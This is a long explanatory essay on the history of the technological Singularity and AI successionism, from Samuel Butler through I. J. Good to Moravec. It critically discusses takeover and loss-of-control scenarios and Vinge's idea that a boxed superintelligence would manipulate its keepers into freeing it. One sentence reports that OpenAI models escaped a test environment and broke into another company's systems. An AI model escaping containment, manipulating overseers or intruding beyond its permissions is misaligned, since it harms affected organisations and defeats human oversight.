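# The Singularity and the idea that humans should give way to machines: the claim, its history and its critics

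## What the story claims, and the terms it uses

The technological Singularity is a supposed point at which technical progress, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast or too strange for people to predict or steer. Writers have speculated since the 1860s that machines might surpass their makers, and since the 1980s "Singularity" has been the usual name for the moment when they do. Many people use the word only to make a forecast. Some also recommend that humanity accept the outcome, let machines take its place, or move human minds into computers.

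The word came back into the news in 2026. In July Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, in a speech he published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (2026). It is far from clear that they meant the same thing.

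### What the words mean

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge did much to spread the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the creation of intelligence greater than human, after which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought superhuman intelligence was essential, because fast progress without it would bring only a glut of technical riches.

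Other writers use the word "singularity" differently. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses it for the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965, in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge around 2045, and his readers often take the word to mean that merger. Clark means scientific progress so fast that people struggle to keep up.

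One of these conditions can be met without the others. If AI doubled the output of every laboratory on Earth while scientists still chose the questions and, with effort, understood the answers, Clark's condition would be nearly met, Vinge's would not be met, and Kurzweil's would not be relevant. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, makes a similar point about the technology executives who used the word in 2026, and notes that Altman had been more careful in writing. In his June 2025 essay, Altman described a "larval version" of machine self-improvement and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term.

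A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition is wider and covers any such intellect, so a person whose mind technology had improved enough would also qualify, as AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out. Chess programs beat all human players but are not superintelligent, because they excel at only one task. In November 2026 Elon Musk announced that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", as Mint reported in *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. The discussion was about a proof, found with the help of AI, of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Such a proof is a remarkable achievement, but it is in a single field and so does not show superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

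"Smarter" can mean different things. Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster than ours from one that is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind run at very high speed would ever produce a human insight, even after living through a thousand years. He thought most speculation about superintelligence considered only the faster kind. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a lower bar than either, because it means a machine that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. Many writers treat it as a milestone on the way to the Singularity.

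Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds beyond their present limits, for instance by slowing ageing or improving memory. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, expected humanity to transcend its limits while remaining human. Posthumanism, in this debate, is the hope for successors that are no longer human. (An academic school that criticises humanism has the same name but different concerns.) A transhumanist who wants to reach 150 in good health need not care about posthuman successors, although some transhumanists regard enhancement as a step towards them.

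### Four claims in one story

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, set out to break the subject into separate theses, because its author had found no general overview that did so to his liking. For the question of whether humans should give way to machines, four claims matter:

1. Machines will surpass people at nearly every intellectual task. This is a prediction.
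2. Nobody can stop it. This is a claim of inevitability.
3. People will lose control of the future, or disappear. This is a claim about consequences.
4. People should accept this. This is a value judgement.

None of the claims in the list implies the next, though speakers often move from the first to the last as if each did.

People can predict superintelligence without believing it is inevitable. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US Congress, responded to a warning of approaching superintelligence by calling for a ban on it, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A ban makes sense only if it could work, so her forecast is that machines will surpass people if the companies carry on as they are. The warning came from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and rejected a "handover"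 of society to AI, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*.

Vinge took the opposite view. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote, and he gave competition as the reason. Each advance in automation gives its owner an economic or military edge, so a country that forbids the research only ensures that somebody else gets the result first. This is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among rivals, which would depend on whether each could check that the others were keeping their word. Vinge simply asserted that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity. He did allow that it might never happen if single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, which would leave the computers of 1993 as much as ten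 billion times less powerful than the brain.

A person can also believe that nobody can stop such machines from arriving and still deny that people will lose control. Nobody could have stopped the spread of electricity, one might say, and people did not lose the future to it. The engineer Eric Drexler, as Vinge reports him, expected superhuman machines in the near future and saw the danger in them, but thought people could use them safely by confining them physically or building rules into them. Vinge replied that a mind running a million times faster than its keepers' would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He also thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition would then favour machines without them. So Vinge and Drexler could agree completely that the machines are coming and still disagree about whether people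 can keep control of them.

The third claim describes machine succession, the passing of control over the future from humans to machines, whether or not anyone wants it. The fourth is that this would be good. Someone can expect machine succession without approving of it, just as they can expect the glaciers to melt and be sorry about it.

"Accepting" machine succession can mean resigning oneself to it as unavoidable, or it can mean welcoming it. It can be wise to come to terms with death, but that does not make death good or give anyone a reason to hurry it. AI successionism is acceptance in the second sense, the view that machine succession would be good or right even if humans died out. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff attacks it as the demand that people "pass the torch". Successionism does not depend on the other three claims, since a philosopher could believe that superior minds would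 deserve to inherit the world while doubting that anybody will ever build one.

### Five outcomes that people confuse

"Humans give way to machines" can describe at least five different futures.

In replacement, machines run the world and humans die out or live on at its edges. Vinge thought extinction was possible but might not be the most frightening outcome, since machines could treat humans in any of the ways humans treat animals.

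In a merger, people keep pace with machines by joining their brains to them. Vinge listed this among the routes to the Singularity, suggesting that interfaces between person and computer might become so intimate that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. The best outcome he could imagine was that humans "would become their own successors". He had hoped to find this route clearly safer than building a separate machine, but did not. One of his readers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create a rather sinister elite, and Vinge added that humans are deadly competitors in a way that a mind built from scratch might not be.

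Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways to do it. Surgeons could gradually replace parts of the brain with artificial ones, or engineers could scan the whole brain and load the result into a computer. He thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core altogether, so a merger with machines may end in uploading. It is unclear whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. If the scan leaves the original brain unharmed, both the upload and the person still in the body could claim to be the original, and the person in the body may not feel that he has been saved. Believers and doubters therefore disagree about whether uploading is survival or replacement by a copy.

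Under a benevolent machine, people survive and may live very well, but they no longer decide anything important. Such a machine is hard to distinguish from a useful servant. Vinge began one passage with a "willing slave" a thousand times more capable than its owner and ended it, a few sentences later, with a universe "filled with benevolent gods". The claim about consequences has two separate parts, because people can lose control of the future, as they do here, without disappearing.

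The remaining possibility is displacement that nobody chose. A company lets software set its prices because its rivals do. The software does better than the staff who check it, so the company stops paying for the checks, and in time nobody there could do the job by hand. Armies and ministries face the same pressure. Nobody decides to hand over the world, and no machine has to seize it. Vinge's argument about competition explains why each step is taken, and he saw an early symptom in the shrinking share of humanity whose work was still truly productive. The end state might look just like replacement, but the remedy differs. People who plan to hand over control can be argued with or outvoted. Because nobody plans displacement, stopping it would take rules that bind all the competitors at once.

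### Some real statements, sorted

In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, told an audience in Toronto that machines would probably take over and that humanity was likely "just a passing stage" in the evolution of intelligence. "That's my best guess and I hope I'm wrong", he added, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. Hinton makes both the prediction and the claim about consequences, and the outcome he describes sounds like replacement. By hoping he is wrong, he rejects the value judgement. He also did not treat the outcome as settled. Three days before the talk, he and 23 other experts had called for steps that included spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, which would be a waste of money if nothing could change the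 result.

Altman thinks that the Singularity is under way and will be "hugely positive" for the world. He is making an optimistic prediction, and he does not call for humans to step aside. Enthusiasm for the Singularity is a different position from AI successionism, and criticism that treats them as the same will not apply to many of the people it is aimed at.

In *The future of AI*, the summary of a talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton comes much closer to making the full set of claims. He suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case" people should embrace it. The step from inevitability to approval requires a further premise, that the universe's next stage is good.

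Marcus rejects most of these claims. In July 2026 he wrote that the Singularity had not arrived under any of the usual definitions, and that humans had not lost control: "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." He thinks mainly greed stops people from doing so. But he also wrote that "we just are not actually there yet", which leaves open whether the Singularity will come later.

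### Why fear and hope share their premises

Hinton fears a future very like the one Sutton welcomes. Both men treat intelligence as something a machine can have more of than a person, and expect machines to keep gaining it. They also assume that the more intelligent party ends up in charge. An entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the usual reason: intelligence made humans the dominant species, so much smarter agents would matter more than anything before them. Vinge noticed that his post-Singularity world could look like many of humanity's happiest dreams or a lot like his worst case, depending on how he viewed it.

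Someone who rejects the story's premises has no reason to share the fear or the hope that rests on them. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week quotes in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, argue that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". Current AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do, so in their view it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. Their objection is weaker against a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, because we could say it was ahead without a single scale of intelligence.

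News of faster progress can make people who accept the premises more hopeful or more fearful. Altman made his hopeful remark days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and a reader could take the two together as grounds for either feeling. The remaining disagreement is partly factual, about whether people would keep a say in events or do well without one. It is also about value, including whether a universe of brilliant machines and no people would be a loss, which measuring a machine's abilities will not settle.

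## From Samuel Butler to the intelligence explosion, 1863 to 1965

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its author was Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old English sheep farmer who had got hold of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived in the colony. He had already sent the paper an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory, as *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts. In the letter, he applied the theory to machinery, asking what sort of creature would succeed humans as master of the earth and answering that people were building it themselves.

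### Butler's argument from evolution

Butler argued that machines formed a new kingdom, following animals as animals had followed plants and plants had followed minerals. He traced all machines back to the lever and described lines of descent among them. The pocket watch, for example, came from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day make clocks extinct. He compared human use to natural selection, because people copy and improve the machines that serve them and drop the rest. Under this selection, machines had advanced by "gigantic strides" while animals had hardly changed. People were also giving machines the power to regulate themselves, which would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. Butler concluded that, in the course of ages, humans would find themselves the inferior race.

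Butler argued that machines could become masters by becoming indispensable, even if people selected them for their usefulness. Selection alone ought to make them better servants, just as a breeder who keeps the most obedient dogs gets obedient dogs. But every day, he wrote, more men were tending machines like slaves, and more were spending their whole lives improving them. In this early description of displacement that nobody chose, no one wants a machine for a master, but dependence grows as each owner seeks a better engine.

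In Butler's letter, the machines would treat humans kindly, much as humans treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. Butler wrote that people would probably be better off tame than wild, and supported this with the claim that meat-eating has, on balance, made farm animals happier. People would be safe only as long as the machines needed their labour, and he noted that machines were already helping to make other machines.

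Butler then called for "war to the death" against the machines. He wanted his readers to destroy every one and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took it as proof that humans were already slaves and had acquiesced in it. So the earliest version of the story predicts that machines will succeed humans, claims that this is inevitable and describes the loss of control, but rejects the advice to accept it.

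The letter was the first part of the novel *Erewhon* (1872) that Butler wrote. In the novel, a traveller finds a hidden country whose people destroyed most of their machinery centuries earlier, after a scholar frightened them with a treatise called the "Book of the Machines". Following years of argument over a washerwoman's mangle, they had decided to spare only inventions more than 271 years old.

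The treatise also argues that the dullness of present machines does not rule out conscious ones later. Anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have denied that conscious beings could ever come from it, and would have been wrong. This removes one reason for calling conscious machines impossible, but it gives no reason to expect them, since most lifeless matter never gives rise to conscious beings. The scholar also answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce. Red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system, and the scholar argues that people are the reproductive system of machines in the same way.

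A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A spade, for example, lengthens the forearm. Machines are therefore part of us, he argues, and not a rival race. He loses the debate, but later writers took up his idea.

Some reviewers took the machine chapters of *Erewhon, or Over the Range* for a joke at Darwin's expense. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, where he professed the deepest admiration for Darwin and hinted that his target was another book's misuse of analogy. He told Darwin in a letter that he meant Bishop Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity, and that he had first worked up the machine idea for fun. By this account, he used the argument to show how plausible a clever writer can make an absurd conclusion look.

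Yet Butler kept returning to the idea. In a later preface to *Erewhon* he wrote that he had rewritten and enlarged the letter in 1865. A companion article, which looked at machines from a different point of view, eventually led him to a theory of heredity that he believed "to be quite sound". He probably thought the likeness between machines and organisms was real but never expected machines to take over. Some later readers adopted the forecast without the joke.

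### Resurrection and the Omega Point

In Butler's story, the machines' takeover has no purpose. Other writers, for religious or near-religious reasons, believed that evolution had a goal and that people had a duty to help evolution reach it.

Russian Cosmism was a current of thought that sought to conquer death and settle space through science. Its founder, Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), was a Moscow librarian and a devout Orthodox Christian. After his death, his followers published his writings as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*. Fedorov regarded death as a defect in nature that people could learn to repair, and he thought the living owe a debt to the parents and ancestors who gave them life. He concluded that humanity had a duty to stop fighting wars, turn its armies and science on nature, and physically raise everyone who has ever died. Because the earth would not hold them all, people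 would have to settle other worlds.

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had studied in Fedorov's library as a teenager, kept Fedorov's idea of settling space but largely dropped his idea of resurrecting the dead. He became a schoolteacher and in 1903 published the basic equation of rocket flight. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925), he imagined perfected beings spreading from star to star and painlessly eliminating lower forms of life to spare them the suffering of evolving.

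Fedorov's and Tsiolkovsky's ideas imply opposite answers to whether humans should give way. Fedorov's plan includes everyone, even the dead, and it is hard to see how he could have accepted a successor that abandoned its ancestors. Tsiolkovsky allowed the more perfect being to decide which lives were worth continuing. Cosmists therefore did not share a single attitude to human extinction. Cosmism matters to the later history because Rushkoff claims that its ideas reached Silicon Valley through Esalen, a retreat centre in California.

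Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, argued that evolution has an end point. His Church refused to let him publish *The Phenomenon of Man*, which came out only after his death in 1955. In his account, matter has grown steadily more complex, and consciousness rises with complexity. He believed that human beings have surrounded the planet with a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere. As people multiply and communicate more closely, he argued, this layer will draw together towards a single centre, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. He insisted that individuals would become more fully themselves in this union. In a 1947 essay he welcomed the new electronic computers, but only as an aid to collective thought on the way to a union of persons.

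The biologist Peter Medawar wrote a scathing review of the English translation in 1961, accusing Teilhard of having deceived himself before he deceived his readers. Another objection is that increasing complexity in some lineages does not show that evolution has a goal, especially since most living things are still bacteria.

Julian Huxley, an atheist, wrote a friendly introduction to the same translation. His 1957 essay "Transhumanism" keeps Teilhard's idea that evolution has a direction but leaves out God. Huxley wrote that it was as if humanity had suddenly become managing director of the business of evolution without being asked whether it wanted the job. He hoped humanity would do that job through better education, better living conditions and the study of human possibilities. He was also a prominent eugenicist. Machines play almost no part in the essay. Later transhumanists could take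 from him the idea that the human species is unfinished and that humans have a responsibility to finish it.

### Bernal's brains in cylinders

J. D. Bernal, one of Huxley's circle, had gone much further a generation earlier. According to McCray (2015), in *Worldly Devils*, he was an Irish crystallographer and a committed Marxist, and at least three of his protégés won Nobel prizes. His short book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) described how people might turn themselves into something else.

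Bernal's reasoning starts close to that of Butler's second Erewhonian. When an ape-like ancestor first picked up a stone, he argued, it altered its own body by adding a foreign substance. Clothes and spectacles continued the process, and the "decisive step" would come when people put the foreign parts inside living tissue. He thought the rest of the body was becoming a burden, and reckoned that a civilised worker's limbs were parasites that used nine-tenths of the energy in his food.

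Bernal then told what he called a fable. An eminent physiologist breaks his neck and has to choose between his body and his life. He keeps only his brain, since a brain supplied with fresh blood is alive and can think. Surgeons attach its nerves to instruments that carry messages in and out. In time this becomes the regular second half of a life. People spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the flesh, for dancing, poetry and love-making. They then pass through an unpleasant chrysalis stage and live on as brains in short, rigid cylinders with artificial organs. The new man could see infra-red and X-rays and work machinery at great distances. Bernal admitted that the new man would look monstrous, but wrote that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end".

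Bernal reasoned that if a nerve can connect to an electrical device, it can connect to another brain. He expected linked minds to share memories and feelings until they worked as one organism, which would live on as old members died and new ones replaced them. Later, synthetic parts would replace brain cells one by one. Bernal assumed, without arguing for it, that this would not break the continuity of consciousness, a claim people now dispute. Chalmers would later describe gradual replacement as one of the routes to uploading. Bernal expected the heritage of the original human line to dwindle eventually to a curious relic, and thought consciousness might finally dissolve into light.

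Bernal expected only scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the population, to change themselves. The unaltered majority would enjoy peace, plenty and the arts, kept docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom". If they ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late. The changed people might move into space and leave the earth to the others as a human zoo, run so well that its inhabitants never suspected they were in one. But there might not be room for both, and then the "better organized beings" would have to reduce the numbers of the rest in self-defence.

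Bernal gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He saw several obstacles. Science needed technicians and money from outside, and it had to recruit talent from the whole population. He also thought that most scientists resembled their neighbours in everything but their work and would be shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. He expected these obstacles to weaken with time.

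Bernal conceded that the programme must look pointless to people now. He argued for accepting it anyway, because people come to want new things as they get what they want, so today's desires are a poor standard for judging the distant future. An educated Athenian might not have thought much of modern civilisation either. This is a fair warning against smugness, but it is not a good reason to accept the programme, because it would excuse any future whose inhabitants approved of it, including the contented inmates of the zoo. Bernal did leave the matter open. He ends the book's chapter on possibility by asking whether people will turn away once they have seen where their actions lead.

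The press treated the book as entertainment. *The Man of the Future*, a 1929 newspaper notice in the Papers Past archive, called it "briskly dogmatic and provocative". The successors to humanity he imagined were still human in origin and, at least at first, had a living brain at the centre. Butler's idea of a separate race of machines returned only with the electronic computer.

### The computer enters the story

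Alan Turing, whose theoretical work underlies the modern computer, had been fond of *Erewhon* since his teens. In about 1951 he gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on a BBC discussion programme in Manchester. He asked his listeners to suppose that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described.

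In another broadcast that year Turing said that people might keep machines subservient by switching off the power "at strategic moments", but that the species would still feel greatly humbled. He put the danger within the next thousand years. As with Butler, readers have disagreed about how much of this was a joke. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, called it "comic-strip stuff", and Turing did enjoy teasing intellectuals, who he said would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs. But Turing, unlike Butler, had proposed a mechanism. In a 1950 paper he suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, with an experimenter choosing among variations faster than natural selection could. In the talk he says that machines would improve by conversation, but he doesn't explain why this would take them far past their teachers.

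The word "singularity" entered this history second-hand, through an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, published the following year, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For instance, 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero. Near an essential singularity, within any distance however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so it approaches no single value, not even infinity. Ulam did not explain whether von Neumann meant the term so exactly.

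The remark is about technology in general and does not mention superhuman machines. Vinge, who later made the word famous, conceded in *Technological Singularity* that von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind.

In his 1955 Fortune essay *Can We Survive Technology*, von Neumann argued that the branches of technology are so intertwined that people cannot suppress an objectionable one without giving up all technical progress. Cellarius had faced the same choice and declared war on every machine. Von Neumann preferred to deal with problems as they arose, using patience and good judgement. He overstated the difficulty of banning a single technology. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without giving up biological research. The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban, which suggests that checking compliance is a bigger problem than separating one technology from the rest.

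Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried about a more immediate danger. In "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science* in 1960, he rejected the idea that a machine can do only what people have put into it. A draughts program that learned from its own games had already beaten the man who wrote it. Wiener feared that machines would act too fast for people to intervene. If nobody can interrupt a machine, its users need to be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. He imagined a military computer, trained on war games, that might win on points while sacrificing everything its country cared about, including the country's survival.

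Wiener warned about a machine that follows its instructions and has no goals of its own. His warning is much harder to dismiss than Butler's or Turing's because it does not depend on any forecast that machines will become cleverer than people in general.

### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician, had worked with Turing on German naval codes during the war. He returned to the idea of runaway machines for years before he wrote its best-known statement. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already described an "explosion" that would follow once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and said that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in three sentences. Spelled out, with a premise that he left unstated, it runs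 like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. (Good does not say this.)
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
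6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

Good's definition and his remark about design are hard to fault, and the third line follows from them. Whether anyone can build the first such machine is a separate question, on which Good offered a forecast. The explosion itself rests on the unstated premise. A machine may be a better designer than its makers and still face a harder problem, because they have already found the easy improvements. The explosion therefore depends on whether the designer's skill grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining work.

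A small example shows how much hangs on this. Give the first machine an ability of 100 points, and suppose that it designs a successor 10 points better. Let each later gain be *r* times the one before. After *n* generations the ability is

100 + 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹).

The table compares growing returns, where each gain is 1.5 times the last (*r* = 1.5), with shrinking returns, where each gain is half the last (*r* = 0.5).

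| Generation | Growing returns | Shrinking returns |
|---|---|---|
| First machine | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 115 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 117.5 |
| 5 | 232 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 119.98 |

In both columns every machine designs a better machine, as Good said it could. With growing returns the tenth successor is more than twelve times as able as the first machine, while with shrinking returns no machine ever reaches 120. If each redesign took a second instead of a year, the machines with shrinking returns would only level off sooner.

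In the borderline case, every gain is 10 points. If the first redesign takes a year and a machine with twice the ability works twice as fast, ability doubles about every seven years. This compound growth would eventually leave people behind, but it would take decades, much longer than the word "explosion" suggests.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, admitted that there might be a "ceiling" to machine intelligence, in which case the hope of explosive progress would rest on specially bred men and women. He suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become unbalanced, just as companies and countries can be too large to run. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. His best reason was that human limits look accidental. Neurons may already be as small as they can be, and a bigger head would make people top-heavy, but neither limit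 applies to machines. This is a good argument against the view that intelligence must stop at the human level, but it does not show that returns would not diminish beyond it. For the first step beyond the human level, he had only a guess that doubling the cost of a machine with ordinary human abilities would "fairly probably" make it ultraintelligent.

I. J. Good predicted the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine too early. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the century ended. He was closer on the design, which he expected to be a very large artificial neural network that learned partly by reward and punishment and handled ordinary language with ease.

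As Gizmodo pointed out, people who quote the argument usually leave out the condition that the machine be docile. The condition is also odd, because the machine is to tell people how to control it, so they must trust its advice before they have the control that would make trusting it safe. In 1959 Good had said that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which is the same problem Wiener had raised. By 1962 he wanted a single machine under the United Nations, and suggested that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines could meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

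None of this amounts to a wish for humans to step aside. The 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good tried to estimate the machine's value by comparing it with the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose value to the world somebody had put at £100,000 million. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, "although the sign is uncertain", since it might save the human race or make it redundant. In an autobiographical note of 1998, which the writer James Barrat published in *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good said he now suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by machines, and he compared them to lemmings.

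## Robot heirs, uploaded minds and the name "Singularity", 1979 to 1994

Good suspected that machines might make people redundant, but he never said that people should welcome this. Hans Moravec, who built robots as a graduate student at Stanford University in the 1970s, said they should. He set out his reasons in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976), an essay that the science-fiction magazine *Analog* printed in 1979. He developed them over the next decade, above all in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

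### Moravec's robot heirs

Moravec based his forecast on cost. A machine only as clever as a person would be cheaper to make and run, would never tire, and could work where keeping a human alive is very expensive. Its owners would also use it to design better machines. He expected the difference to matter most in space, where people need air, gravity and shielding, while a robot could run on raw sunlight. Humans and machines would settle the solar system together at first, but the humans would become a "parasitic drag" as the machines improved. Settlements with more machines per person would grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero and "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes" inherited the universe.

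The ratio of humans to robots could fall to near zero without anyone dying, since ten billion people could live among a quadrillion robots. Moravec (1978), in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, wrote that humans "will not necessarily become fewer", though he promised them very little. He expected the machines to keep a record of everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, and thought they could rebuild a whole human community from it "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose". He did not say what that circumstance might be or why the machines would act on it.

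Moravec argued that people should rejoice at this prospect, because everyone has to die and can live on only through children and culture. Robots would carry on the culture, so they would be a kind of children. But someone who accepts death because her grandchildren will carry on is relying on having grandchildren, and in Moravec's future there might not be any.

He also asked why any sane person would not simply delay building the machines. If the United States alone stopped developing technology, he wrote, it would soon succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners. If everybody stopped, humanity would almost certainly go extinct, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or an invasion from the stars would destroy it. But he argued that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

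The arithmetic behind that last claim is sound. If disasters have a 10 per cent chance of destroying a civilisation in each millennium, its chance of lasting 50 millennia is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one per cent, and keeps falling towards zero after that. If growth halves the danger every millennium, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the chance of survival never drops below 81 per cent. But in Moravec's story the survivor is the machine culture, so it is not obvious what humans gain by building their replacements to escape an asteroid. An asteroid big enough to kill everybody hits Earth perhaps once in a hundred million years, so waiting a century or two would add almost nothing to the risk.

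By the time of *Mind Children*, Moravec had moved to Carnegie Mellon University and was describing the replacement of humans by machines as a stage in evolution. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), adapted from the book, traced a line from genes through learning and culture to machines that design their own successors. Moravec doubted that genetic engineering could let humans keep up with machines, since protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and neurons switch less than a thousand times a second. He wrote that an engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", and that only "human chauvinists" would see any advantage in one. Later writers made the same complaint using the term speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight only because it belongs to another species.

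### How much computing a brain needs

Moravec wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough for all this. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system. About a million fibres carry its results to the brain, and each reports roughly ten times a second on some feature of a small patch of the image, such as an edge or a movement. Computer-vision programs needed at least 100 instructions to work out one such result. So the retina does the work of

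1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second,

which was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise, which gave 10 trillion instructions per second. He had also plotted how much computing a dollar had bought since 1900 and found that it grew a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

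Moravec revised both the estimate and the dates several times. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), he dropped the compromise, scaled by volume alone and arrived at 100 trillion instructions per second. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to reach the necessary power in the 2020s.

| Written | What Moravec expected | When |
|---|---|---|
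| 1976–78 | Machines that think as well as people | In about 10 years |
| 1976–78 | The same at the price of a pocket calculator | About 15 years after that |
| 1978 | "Truly smart machines" | By 2010 |
| 1988–89 | Brain-scale power in a supercomputer | Around 2010 |
| 1988–89 | Brain-scale power in a personal computer | Around 2030 |
| 1998 | Brain-scale power in cheap machines | 2020s |
| 2009 | Robots more intelligent than people | Well before 2050 |

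As of 2026, the hardware dates Moravec gave in 1988 and 1998 look good. Katja Grace (2015), who studies AI forecasts, found that prices were in line with his earlier estimates and knew of no evidence for the slowdown that had led him in 2009 to postpone his date. By 2025, a consumer graphics card for video games could do about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. An arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the order of magnitude is right.

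The graphics card does not think like a person, though. Moravec's figure covers the computing needed to run a mind but not to produce one, and training a large AI model takes vastly more computing than answering a question with it. He was also wrong about how AI would develop. He expected the fastest progress on the hardest problems to come from robots that worked their way up through the abilities of animals, and wrote that artificial neural networks seemed at their best on the simple learning of creatures like slugs. Large neural networks learned to write essays and computer programs before anyone could sell a robot that would cook gourmet meals and clean any bathroom, two of the jobs he had imagined for the robots of the early 2000s. His guess that by 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" ready-made from the AI industry was closer.

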